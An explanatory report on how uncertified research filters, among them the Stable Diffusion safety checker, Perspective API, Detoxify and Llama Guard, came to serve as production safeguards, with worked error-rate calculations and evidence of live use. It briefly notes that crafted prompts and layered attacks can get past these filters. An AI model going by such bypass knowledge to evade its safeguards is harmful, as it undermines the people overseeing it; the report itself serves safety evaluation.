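# How uncertified research safety tools become de facto production safeguards

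## What guardrails are, and what it means for one to be certified

A guardrail is software that checks, blocks or alters what goes into or comes out of an AI model while the model is in use. Companies put guardrails around chatbots, image generators and AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) to prevent problems such as abuse, leaked card numbers and instructions for making weapons. Many of these tools began as research models or early toolkits, and some are now used in commercial products in roles nobody has certified them for.

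A guardrail checks the messages that pass between a user and a language model. *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "You dotard, I really hate this stuff" into a chatbot. A program called an orchestrator first sends the message to a detector for hateful and profane language. If the detector flags the message, the user gets a warning and the chatbot's language model never receives it. Otherwise, the model writes a reply, which the detector also checks. If the detector flags the reply, the user gets a warning instead of seeing it.

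An input filter checks what the user sends to the model, and an output filter checks the model's response. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) describes this kind of filtering as a widespread practice in most chat applications. It also notes that the filter has to be fast because the user is waiting while it runs. A developer might therefore run a guard model with 1 billion parameters on live traffic and keep one with 27 billion for cleaning data offline.

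Some guardrails are plain rules. Red Hat, the software company where Misiura and colleagues work, supplies detectors that look for the pattern of a credit card or social security number, and anyone can read the pattern to see what it will match. A guard model, which labels text or images as safe or unsafe, is a learned component. Its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification, so an engineer cannot open the file and find the rule. *Introducing any-guardrail*, a post from the software company Mozilla.ai, describes two common builds, a small classifier that developers have trained on labelled examples and a general language model instructed to act as a judge.

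### How often a filter is wrong

A guard model usually produces a score, often between 0 and 1, and the threshold is the score at which the system treats an item as unsafe. (Red Hat's sample configuration sets it at 0.5.) Lowering the threshold catches more harm and also blocks more harmless messages. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are truly unsafe. The counts here are invented:

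| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Harmless messages | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter catches, here 130 out of 200, or 65%. The miss rate is the remaining share, 35%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 490 out of 9,800, or 5%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 94.4% in this table. Using no filter at all would score higher, at 98%, because 98% of the traffic was harmless. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a filter's errors are mostly missed harmful items or flagged harmless ones. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested a set of models on the same items, about half of them harmful. Two general-purpose models had similar accuracy, Gemma-2-9B at 83% and GPT-4.1-mini at 85%. But Gemma missed 7.5% of the harmful items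 and flagged 27% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4.1-mini missed 25% and flagged 6%.

Hu also tested four dedicated guard models. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but two missed a large share of harmful items, 34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the tests included many others, so much of what it missed was harm its makers never meant it to catch. A deployer who assumed wider coverage would still be exposed to that harm.

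Whether a filter's error rates are acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. Hu combines these in a formula, R = (1 − π)·FA + π·λ·Miss, where π is the share of traffic that is harmful, FA and Miss are the false positive and false negative rates, and λ is the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the numbers in the table, R is 0.049 + 0.007λ. With no filter, there are no false alarms and all harmful traffic gets through, so R is 0.02λ. The filter is therefore worth having only if a miss is more than about 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easily true for a filter against suicide instructions, but may not be for one against mild rudeness.

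But π is often unknown. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which compares a new guard model with existing ones, scores them at a threshold of 0.5 and notes that developers often lack the mix of harmful and harmless items needed to set the threshold well. Live systems also tend to have a tighter limit on false positives than the tests do. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), companies keep the false positive rate small to avoid blocking ordinary users. A limit of 1% would allow 98 false alarms in the table above instead of 490. At that limit, one guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict kept only about a tenth of its recall. Nearly all its scores (99.8%) were exactly zero or one, leaving few intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. A published recall figure can therefore be correct but measured at a setting no company would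 use.

Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but there is also a theoretical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a guard as "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one. A guard can trivially be sound by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything. The paper examines whether one guard can be both, and, as its title indicates, the answer in general is no. This limit doesn't determine how small the errors can get in a particular product, which is what a deployer needs to know.

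### From researcher to user

Four parties are involved in taking a filter from training to everyday use. The researcher trains and releases it. The packager wraps it in a software library or cloud service so that others can call it without knowing how it works. The deployer builds it into a product or service for real people, and the user is the person typing. One company can hold several of these roles.

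Packaging makes a filter easy to adopt. In Mozilla.ai's library, a developer can switch guardrails by changing a name in a line of code. Red Hat's orchestrator can run detectors built on models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Neither step changes what the researcher originally tested. *Introducing any-guardrail* says that most open-source guardrails come from a research setting where running speed was not the main concern. It also reports that one of the biggest complaints about guard models is that they do not work in a company's own context, because the filter's categories of harm don't match the company's or the live text is unlike the training text.

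Part of the problem is that the researcher knows how the filter was trained but has never seen the deployer's traffic, while the deployer has the traffic but may know the filter only as an option in a menu. Someone has to combine the two kinds of knowledge, but a deployer can download the model without anyone doing so.

### What a certificate adds

Certification is one established way to make somebody do it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification in *Conformity assessment* as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue the certificates itself; other bodies do. In practice, certification means that a defined product meets a defined standard under stated conditions. For a guard model, the product definition would have to include the exact version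 of the weights and the threshold, since the same filter has different error rates at 0.5 and 0.9, and the conditions would have to include the languages and kinds of text. A certificate for industrial protective equipment can also include a safety integrity level, which is a grade of dependability.

A benchmark score establishes much less than a certification. ISO distinguishes testing, which determines a characteristic of an object, from certification, which is assurance that the object meets a requirement. Hu's 34.5% is a test result, neither a pass nor a fail, because nobody had set a limit on how many misses Llama Guard 3 could have in a given use. To certify the model for that use, someone would first need to set that limit, show that the test items resemble the intended traffic, and then have an outsider check both.

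A vendor's assurance fails for a different reason. The vendor may name a requirement and honestly believe that the product meets it, but it is judging its own product. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the international vocabulary, which calls a statement by the maker a declaration and a statement by an independent third party certification. The same entry adds that neither statement by itself gives anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

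A certificate for how a company runs itself can also be mistaken for one that covers its guardrails. According to *What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, people most often associate certification with management systems, such as the ISO 9001 standard for quality. Similar programmes exist for information security. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used AI agents and found compliance standards of this kind on record for all but 5, but no information about third-party testing of the agent for 23. A customer can learn something about how a vendor handles data from a security badge on its page, but nothing about the miss rate of its filter.

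Independent assurance of AI products themselves is only beginning. In October 2026, the British standards body BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

### When a tool becomes a de facto safeguard

Lack of a certificate does not make a filter a problem. Plenty of useful software has none. The worrying case is a de facto safeguard, a tool that a live system relies on against some harm although nobody has certified or vouched for it in that role. Three conditions pick it out:

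1. The makers disclaimed fitness for the use, or never claimed it.
2. The tool sits in the path of live traffic.
3. No independent layer stops the same harm.

Makers usually state in writing how their guardrail should be used, though it can take some reading to work out their position. *RealGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model, warns that automated safeguards may miss harmful content and says that deployment should include human oversight and regular evaluation on data from the field in question. A company that ran the model alone would be going against that advice. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), by contrast, expresses the hope that its open guardrail will become a "ready-to-deploy baseline". That is a claim of general readiness, but not of suitability for, say, a counselling service for teenagers. Such a release meets the first condition for some uses and arguably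 not for others.

The condition about other layers is harder, first because it is not obvious what counts as a layer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describe defence-in-depth, in which developers stack safeguards such as refusal training, input and output filters, and monitoring after release, so that one may hold where another fails. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that companies increasingly deploy safety-trained models with filters. If refusal training counts, few filters on a modern chatbot are the only layer. It seems right to count it, but only for harms that the training addressed. A model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent and still repeat a customer's address on request. So a claim that a filter is the only layer has to name the harm. The layers also have to actually be independent, and Bengio and colleagues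 cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn got through several.

The larger obstacle is that deployers rarely publish their architecture. Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 240 entries on safety, evaluation and impact for 30 agents, and found no public information for 135 of the entries. They found no documented guardrails for 9 of the 30 agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments. Still, an empty entry is weak evidence that an agent has no guardrails, and Staufer and colleagues themselves distinguish "none found" from "none".

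Disclosure isn't clearly improving either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly added companies may explain some of the drop, but some developers also stopped publishing information they had published before. What happens to a model after release is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

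Sometimes companies disclose how their guardrails are set up because the law compels them to. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent notices backed by civil penalties to four AI companion services, and it published a summary of their answers in March 2026. eSafety found that Chub AI and Nomi were not monitoring inputs or outputs across all their relevant text, image and video models, and that Chai was not checking outputs across all of its relevant models. It would have been very hard for outsiders to learn this from the services' websites.

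Since evidence of that quality is rare, claims about any particular filter need a grade:

- *Sole layer documented.* The deployer's own technical account, a regulator's finding, a court record or something equally close to the system shows the tool on live traffic and shows that nothing else covers the same harm.
- *Live use documented.* A reliable source names the tool in a running product, but the other layers are unknown, or there are some.
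- *Availability only.* A packager offers the tool, and no source places it in a particular live product.

HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, belongs in the middle grade. Staufer and colleagues report that it uses PurpleLlama, Meta's collection of open safety tools, as a protection layer for the model, and that an outside firm did penetration testing whose results HubSpot has not published. This establishes that PurpleLlama is in live use, but not that it is the only safeguard, because Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, which have their own safety training, and limits what its agents can do through permissions and user roles. Red Hat's orchestrator gets the lowest grade because Misiura and colleagues explain how to install it but name no customer who has. Download counts, however large, also get the lowest grade, since a download can end up in a bank's chatbot or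 on a student's laptop.

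## Image and toxicity classifiers that became default filters

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts, for anyone to download. The model came with a filter called the safety checker, which Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes as "included by default in the overall software package". The filter's stated purpose was to remove images that "may not be desired by the model user". A company that offers the model to the public also needs protection against users who do want such images, which is harder to provide.

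### How the checker decides

The checker is built on CLIP, a model OpenAI developed in January 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). OpenAI trained the encoders together on pictures and captions, mostly from the internet, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. This lets CLIP compare an image directly with a word.

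Cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), is the usual measure of how alike two vectors are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

The checker's developers ran a list of concepts through the text encoder once and stored the resulting vectors. The steps that follow are easiest to read in the code of Bumblebee, a library that reimplements the checker for the programming language Elixir:

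1. Stable Diffusion finishes an image, and CLIP's image encoder turns it into a vector.
2. The checker computes the cosine similarity between that vector and 20 stored ones, of which 17 stand for "unsafe" concepts and 3 for "sensitive" ones.
3. It subtracts from each similarity a threshold that the developers set by hand for that concept.
4. If any sensitive concept comes out above zero, the checker adds 0.01 to the result for every unsafe concept.
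5. If any unsafe concept is then above zero, the checker marks the image as unsafe. In the original version, the user gets a black square instead of the picture.

Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose an image has the vector (3, 4, 0) and the checker stores three unsafe concepts, A, B and C. The vector for A is (4, 3, 0). Both vectors have length 5, and their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5×5), or 0.96.

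| Concept | Stored vector | Similarity | Threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | 0.965 | −0.005 |
| B | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| C | (0, 0, 5) | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

No difference is above zero, so the user sees the image. If the image had also crossed the threshold for a sensitive concept, the checker would have added 0.01 to each row, raising A to +0.005, and the user would have got the black square. A sensitive concept makes the other thresholds a little stricter but can't block an image by itself.

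The checker outputs only yes or no, with no grade of severity, and a match on any one of 17 concepts triggers it. It does not take the prompt as input, so it has no information about what the user was trying to make.

Even a faithful copy of the filter can behave slightly differently from the original. Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* reproduces the original code, which rounds each difference to three decimal places before comparing it with zero. Bumblebee's port doesn't round, so it would flag an image that is over a threshold by 0.0003, while the original would not. This will rarely matter in practice, but strictly speaking, testing one version doesn't establish how the other behaves.

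### From a research model to a default

OpenAI had ruled out this kind of use in its *Model Card* for CLIP, which puts any deployed use, "whether commercial or not", out of scope for the time being. (The version cited here, from OpenAI's Hugging Face repository, is adapted from the card in its code repository.) According to the card, each task needs its own tests because CLIP's performance varies a good deal with the set of categories a developer picks. OpenAI also advised against undeployed uses, such as image search in a constrained setting, unless somebody had tested the model thoroughly with a specific, fixed set of categories.

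The checker has a fixed set of categories, but it is still a deployed use of CLIP. So is Stable Diffusion itself, which uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* describes the image model as "intended for research purposes only". It adds that the training data contains adult material and that the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". The licence, however, allows commercial use, as Stability AI pointed out on release. A company could reasonably conclude from the licence alone that it was free to build a product. If it also read the card, it would look for an additional safety mechanism, and the obvious candidate was the one included in the package.

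*Add safety module functionality to readme*, Hugging Face's change to the model card for Stable Diffusion version 1.4, states that the model is intended to be used with the safety checker in Diffusers, the company's library for running image generators. Diffusers included the checker in its standard Stable Diffusion pipeline, and CompVis added the checker's weights to the version 1.4 repository on 20 August 2022, so developers who loaded the model in the normal way also got the filter. The code change *Merge branch 'add_safety_checker'* makes CompVis's own sampling script import the checker from Diffusers.

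The checker only partly fits the usual pattern of a research tool whose makers disclaim deployed use. The makers of its underlying component did so, but the checker's own makers recommended deploying it, in a passage that gives no error rate.

The safety checker did not remain a default. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, and on 24 November a Hugging Face developer merged a change that stopped the library from warning about the checker for this model (patrickvonplaten, 2022, *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*). In a support thread, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, the pipeline's output has an empty field where the result of the check should be, which suggests that version 2.1 came with the checker off. Stability AI had another safeguard for these models. According to its *Stable Safety*, the company removes unsafe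 images from the training data of the versions it develops alone. But a developer who upgraded from version 1 and assumed that the output filter was still on would have been wrong, and might not have noticed without the warning.

### What it blocks and what it misses

A deployer could not look up what the checker covered. According to the text added to the card, the checker's developers deliberately hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. In the discussion underneath, someone asked natolambert, who proposed that text, for at least broad hints about what the checker detects besides nudity, and the thread has no answer. Two years later, *DiffGuard* (2024), which introduces a rival filter, also criticized the developers for supplying 17 vectors without ever saying what they stood for. This secrecy may slow down an attacker, but it also leaves an honest deployer unable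 to tell which harms still need another filter.

An outside audit in 2022 found that Stable Diffusion's safety checker targets sexual content but ignores violence and gore. Stöckl (2022) cites this finding in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* and also complains that the filter is poorly documented. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) sorted unsafe images into 11 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, but could score the checker on only one of them.

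On that one it did fairly well. Qu and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged images that really are unsafe) as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are the scores for sexual images:

| Classifier | Real-world images | AI-generated images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
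| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.785 would mean that the checker misses about 21% of sexual images. It is more concerning that the checker does worse on AI-generated images than on photographs, since it normally judges only AI-generated images. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-generated images, does better on them than on photographs. Qu and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to differences in style and layout between the two kinds of images.

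Recall drops much further when the images include harms the checker was not built to detect. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), the checker flagged only 40% of the images people had marked unsafe. The paper cautions that the checker concentrates on sexually explicit content and will probably miss violence and harmful stereotypes. Even so, the 40% figure would have been more useful than the F1 score to a deployer who wanted a general safety filter.

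There is some disagreement about false alarms. Stöckl generated 262,040 images, ten for each of 26,204 nouns, with dictionary definitions as prompts. The checker blacked out 4,620 of them, or 1.76%, including some for "system clock". Even if every one of those was a mistake, the checker wrongly blocked fewer than 2% of the pictures. Yet one research team, which was developing a method to keep Stable Diffusion from producing inappropriate images, refused to use the checker in its measurements because the false positive rate was too high. (The team did think it suitable for warning users and withholding images.)

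The two findings are compatible, since a false positive rate depends on the harmless images in the sample. Images of most dictionary nouns are far from the filter's threshold. Pictures of people presumably come closer, and the team used prompts collected because they might lead to inappropriate images. For a product that mainly draws portraits or fashion, 1.76% is probably an underestimate. Some mistakes have no such obvious explanation, such as the black square Boykis got when trying to generate dolphins.

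### Where the checker actually ran

The clearest case of live use is a public demonstration on Hugging Face's site. In *Safety checker is way too sensitive*, the user Krebzonide complained that the demonstration's safety checker kept blocking harmless images. Krebzonide had run a copy without the checker and found the blocked images nearly identical to one that had passed. The maintainers refused to turn the checker off, replying that the model sometimes produced sexual images when they tested it without the checker. This exchange shows that the checker ran on real users' requests and that the maintainers relied on it. We don't know whether anything else screened the prompts, so the case belongs in the middle grade, "live use documented".

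There is less evidence about other services. Stability AI states that its hosted apps and APIs filter both prompts and outputs, but it does not name the filters. The 2022 checker may be one of them, or it may have been replaced.

DeepInfra, a hosting company, offers Stable Diffusion v1-4 on its own servers. Its *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* reproduces the makers' card in full, including the research-only line and the recommendation to use the checker, but doesn't state whether the checker runs on DeepInfra's service. A customer who reads that the model is intended to be used with the checker could easily assume that it runs there.

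CompVis's model page also lists two apps for running the model on one's own computer, Draw Things and DiffusionBee. The listing shows that the apps can load the model, but not whether they use the filter. The filter is a separate program that runs after the image is finished, so an app can include the generator without it. Similarly, the Bumblebee port makes the filter available to Elixir developers but doesn't show that any particular product uses it.

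None of this evidence shows that a commercial product relied on the checker as its only protection. At least one probably did, given how many people could download the package and how little work it took to accept the default, but this is a guess that the published record neither confirms nor rules out.

### Older nudity detectors

Free classifiers of this kind predate image generators. In 2016, Yahoo released open_nsfw, which scores pictures for pornography. NudeNet, a later open-source detector, has long been used in research on image generators. *DiffGuard* notes that it detects only nudity. NudeNet also had the lowest overall score in the table above.

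Researchers commonly pair NudeNet with Q16, a classifier for "morally negative" images that does not cover sexual content, and count an image as unsafe if either one flags it. Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 of 0.665 for the pair on the categories they can cover. Studies have used the pair to judge whether new safety methods for image generators work. A method that scores well on such a test has reduced the unsafe content that NudeNet and Q16 can detect, but a deployer still has to check for the unsafe content they miss.

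### Turning a comment into a score

The most widely used text filter of this type was Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017 and later announced that it was processing 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021). *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) lists the New York Times, Vox Media and the comment platform OpenWeb among the companies that built it into their comment systems.

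The toxicity score comes from a model trained on human-labelled comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive others out of the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelling instructions were looser, since either criterion alone was enough. The model therefore learned a broader definition of toxicity than the one its users had read. It scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It also scored only the first 501 characters, a limit the published documentation did not mention.

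In live use, a comment with a toxicity score of 0.7 usually doesn't have a 70% chance of being toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. Suppose 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that set are toxic, which gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. On a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204 to 1, instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.33 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.048, a probability of about 4.5%. If the forum removed every comment with that score, it would delete about 21 harmless comments for each toxic one.

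This calculation assumes that the toxic and harmless comments on the forum otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, which is generous. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Studies also found that it flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often while missing much hate against marginalised groups. Jigsaw had already found in its own early tests that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. It published that finding and ran a public competition to reduce the problem, a response that Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider. They also warn that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw disclosed so much, and that closed competitors may be no better.

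A hosted filter can also change while the deployer's code stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers that a user could fix in place. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. A website that had tuned its threshold on the earlier version would have been running a much more lenient filter without having decided to. (The Stable Diffusion checker has the opposite weakness. The only later changes on record in its folder, from February 2023, convert the 2022 weights to another file format.)

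### Detoxify and a shared ancestry

Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. It is a language model whose final layer produces one number, z, for each kind of toxicity. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z to a score between 0 and 1, so a z of 0.85 gives a score of 0.70. Anyone can download the weights and keep them, which prevents unannounced retraining from changing the scores.

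Detoxify doesn't settle what a toxicity score means. Unitary trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, and so, as Hartmann and colleagues argue, it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Unitary warned that the model is likely to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. A filter that disregards intent is a poor fit for deleting comments automatically, but it could still be useful for choosing which ones a moderator should read first.

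Perspective and Detoxify derive from the same labelling scheme, so a system that relies on both does not have two independent layers of protection. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 223 papers that used Perspective, and 29 of them used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this. If a company takes a model trained on text filtered by Perspective and runs Detoxify on its output, an insult that the labellers tended to overlook could get past both filters. Testing the model with Perspective, which 61 of the papers used to evaluate language models, wouldn't reveal the problem either.

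### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone toxicity tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026. It told users it would not directly help them migrate, and pointed out that other tools inspired by Perspective exist.

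Discourse, which makes forum software, had an official plugin that sent forum posts to Perspective. After the announcement, staff advised forum operators to switch to a plugin that has a general-purpose language model judge posts according to the operator's instructions. Staff described the replacement as cheaper and more flexible, but it has its own error rates and no equivalent to an operator's old threshold.

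One operator's comment in the Discourse support forum comes close to documenting a community with Perspective as its only safeguard against toxicity. The operator had found an older Gemini model no longer good enough for the community and had "basically" no toxicity tool other than Perspective, but was content to think about it later. Another participant suggested a newer Gemini. The account is first-hand but brief and informal, and the community may also have relied on members who reported posts or moderators who read them, whom the operator didn't count as a tool.

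Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study Perspective and compare other filters with it. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and labelling guidelines. The saved scores won't help a forum judge a new comment on 1 January, and the replacements the researchers examined all fall short in some way. OpenAI's free moderation service also leaves users dependent on a single company, which can change the model without changing its name. Open guard models such as Llama Guard let deployers define harm in the instructions, but this makes deployers responsible for getting the definition right.

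## Llama Guard: an open guard model inside commercial gateways

Llama Guard is a family of guard models that Meta publishes for anyone to download. Each time it runs, it receives a list of hazards as ordinary text, along with the conversation to classify. Detoxify and Perspective instead applied one idea of toxicity, learned in training, to every comment. Since February 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has used Llama Guard to screen prompts and replies for customers who build AI applications.

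### How it reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is itself a language model, so a developer runs it by sending it a text to continue. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has four parts:

1. A task sentence asks for a check of either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. A list gives the hazard categories, each with a code from S1 to S14 and, if the developer wants, a full description.
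3. The conversation follows.
4. A closing instruction asks for a verdict on the last message only, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and the codes of any violated categories on the second.

In Meta's sample code, Llama Guard returns "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons, for the question "how do I make a bomb?" The developer submits a prompt alone to check it, but includes the prompt when checking a chatbot's reply, since "yes, about two grams" could refer to salt or to a poison.

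Llama Guard gives its verdict as a word, and like any language model, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. According to *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for the third version, Meta uses the probability at the first word as the "unsafe" score. A developer can set a threshold on that score, but one who reads only the word is in effect using a threshold of about 0.5.

Thirteen of the categories follow a list from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, and Meta added one for abuse of code-running tools. They range from child sexual exploitation and self-harm to defamation and election misinformation. Category S6 covers specialised medical, legal or financial advice, so leaving it on in a health chatbot may cause the filter to flag the advice the chatbot was built to give.

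According to Meta's documentation, developers can rewrite the categories. But *TRACE* (2026), which evaluates guard models, lists every version of Llama Guard as lacking support for user-defined categories. Both may be right, because the template accepts any text but Meta trained the model on its own list of categories. A deployer who adds a category would have to test whether it works.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

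Meta's researchers introduced Llama Guard in a 2023 paper. According to *TRACE*, they built the first version on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it on 13,997 examples. Versions 2 and 3 followed in 2024, on newer Llama models. For version 3, Meta added human-written and synthetic conversations in more languages to the training data. To reduce false alarms, Meta also added harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse.

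Meta built Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, from Llama 4 Scout, a model whose layers each contain one "shared" expert and sixteen "routed" ones. An expert is a sub-network, and a router decides which routed experts handle a given piece of text. Meta deleted all the routed experts and the routers, which left a model of 12 billion parameters that fits on a single graphics processor. Without further general training, Meta then fine-tuned it on a blend of the data for two Llama Guard 3 models, plus new multilingual examples and conversations with several images.

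### What Meta measured

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 as an output filter. The model card, which NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reproduces, gives these results:

| Content | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Change in recall from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +4 points |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | −2 points |
| Prompts with one image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +10 points |
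| Prompts with several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +20 points |

The filter missed more than half of the unsafe replies outside English. Llama Guard 3 officially supports all seven of the languages (French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai). The gain with several images is large partly because the older model can take only one image, so Meta showed it only the last.

Meta used an in-house test set, whose collection and labelling methods NVIDIA lists as "Undisclosed". The figures are averages across thirteen equally weighted categories, so recall on self-harm, for example, could be far below 69%, and the card has no breakdown by category. Meta also left out rival models, saying that their different safety policies would make a direct comparison misleading.

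Llama Guard 3's measured performance depends heavily on the test set. In the model's own card, Meta reported a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 4% on English replies. Subtracting the changes listed in the newer card gives 65% and 14% for the same model, so its miss rate rose from 7% to 35%. The second test was presumably harder, but Meta doesn't explain the difference. Hu's independent test found a miss rate of 34.5%, close to the newer figure. A deployer who had planned around the first card would have expected a fifth as many misses as the newer card implies.

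Meta is fairly open about other weaknesses. It warns that Llama Guard 4's training data may limit its common sense, language abilities and policy coverage. Judging defamation, intellectual property and elections can require current facts, so Meta recommends "more complex systems" for products that are highly sensitive to those hazards, though it calls the model a good baseline for generic uses. Meta also warns that attackers may bypass the model with specially written prompts. The model does not support AI-generated images, according to Meta, which rules it out as a replacement for the Stable Diffusion safety checker.

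### Why deployers flag instead of blocking

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 English replies, of which 100 (1%) are unsafe. At Meta's reported rates, Llama Guard 4 catches 69 of the unsafe replies and misses 31. It also flags 1,089 (11%) of the 9,900 harmless replies, so only about 6% of its 1,158 flags are correct.

Precision, the share of flagged text that is actually unsafe, was much higher in Meta's test. It was about 55%, calculated as F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) from an F1 of 0.61 and a recall of 0.69. This is approximate because Meta averaged over categories. As with Perspective's scores, the difference arises because unsafe text is much rarer in live use.

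A deployer that blocks every flagged reply removes more than one reply in nine, nearly always because of a false alarm. By Hu's formula, blocking is better than having no filter only if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm (1,089 divided by 69). Missing instructions for a nerve agent would easily meet that threshold, but missing a piece of tax advice probably wouldn't.

This gives a deployer a strong reason to flag replies instead of blocking them, which means recording the verdict and sending the reply anyway. Users then stop complaining about the filter, but all 100 unsafe replies reach them, and the flags are useful only if somebody reads them. Reading 1,158 flags at one minute each takes more than 19 hours. A deployer can reduce the problem by raising the threshold, though the filter will then miss more unsafe replies, or by blocking only the most serious categories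 and flagging the rest.

The 1% is an assumption, and for many products it may be too high. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports unsafe labels on only 4.8% of 560,170 model responses, although the benchmark's prompts probe for hazards. If 0.1% of the chatbot's replies were unsafe, fewer than 1% of the flags would be right. However, Meta's harmless test replies may be harder to judge than everyday conversation, in which case the 11% false alarm rate is too high. A deployer can estimate the share of correct flags with little effort by running the filter on a day's traffic and reading a sample of what it flags.

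### Llama Guard in Cloudflare's AI Gateway

Cloudflare's AI Gateway relays requests from a customer's application to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and passes the replies back. Cloudflare's *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway* announced a screening feature, Guardrails, on 26 February 2025. In the launch post, *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao writes that the feature uses Llama Guard 3 8B, running on Cloudflare's own servers.

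The customer decides whether to screen prompts, replies or both, and sets each hazard category to "ignore", "flag" or "block". Liao describes no threshold setting. If a prompt falls in a blocked category, the gateway returns an error and never contacts the outside model. In Liao's example, a user asks GPT-4o mini how to steal company data undetected, and the gateway blocks the request under category S2, non-violent crimes.

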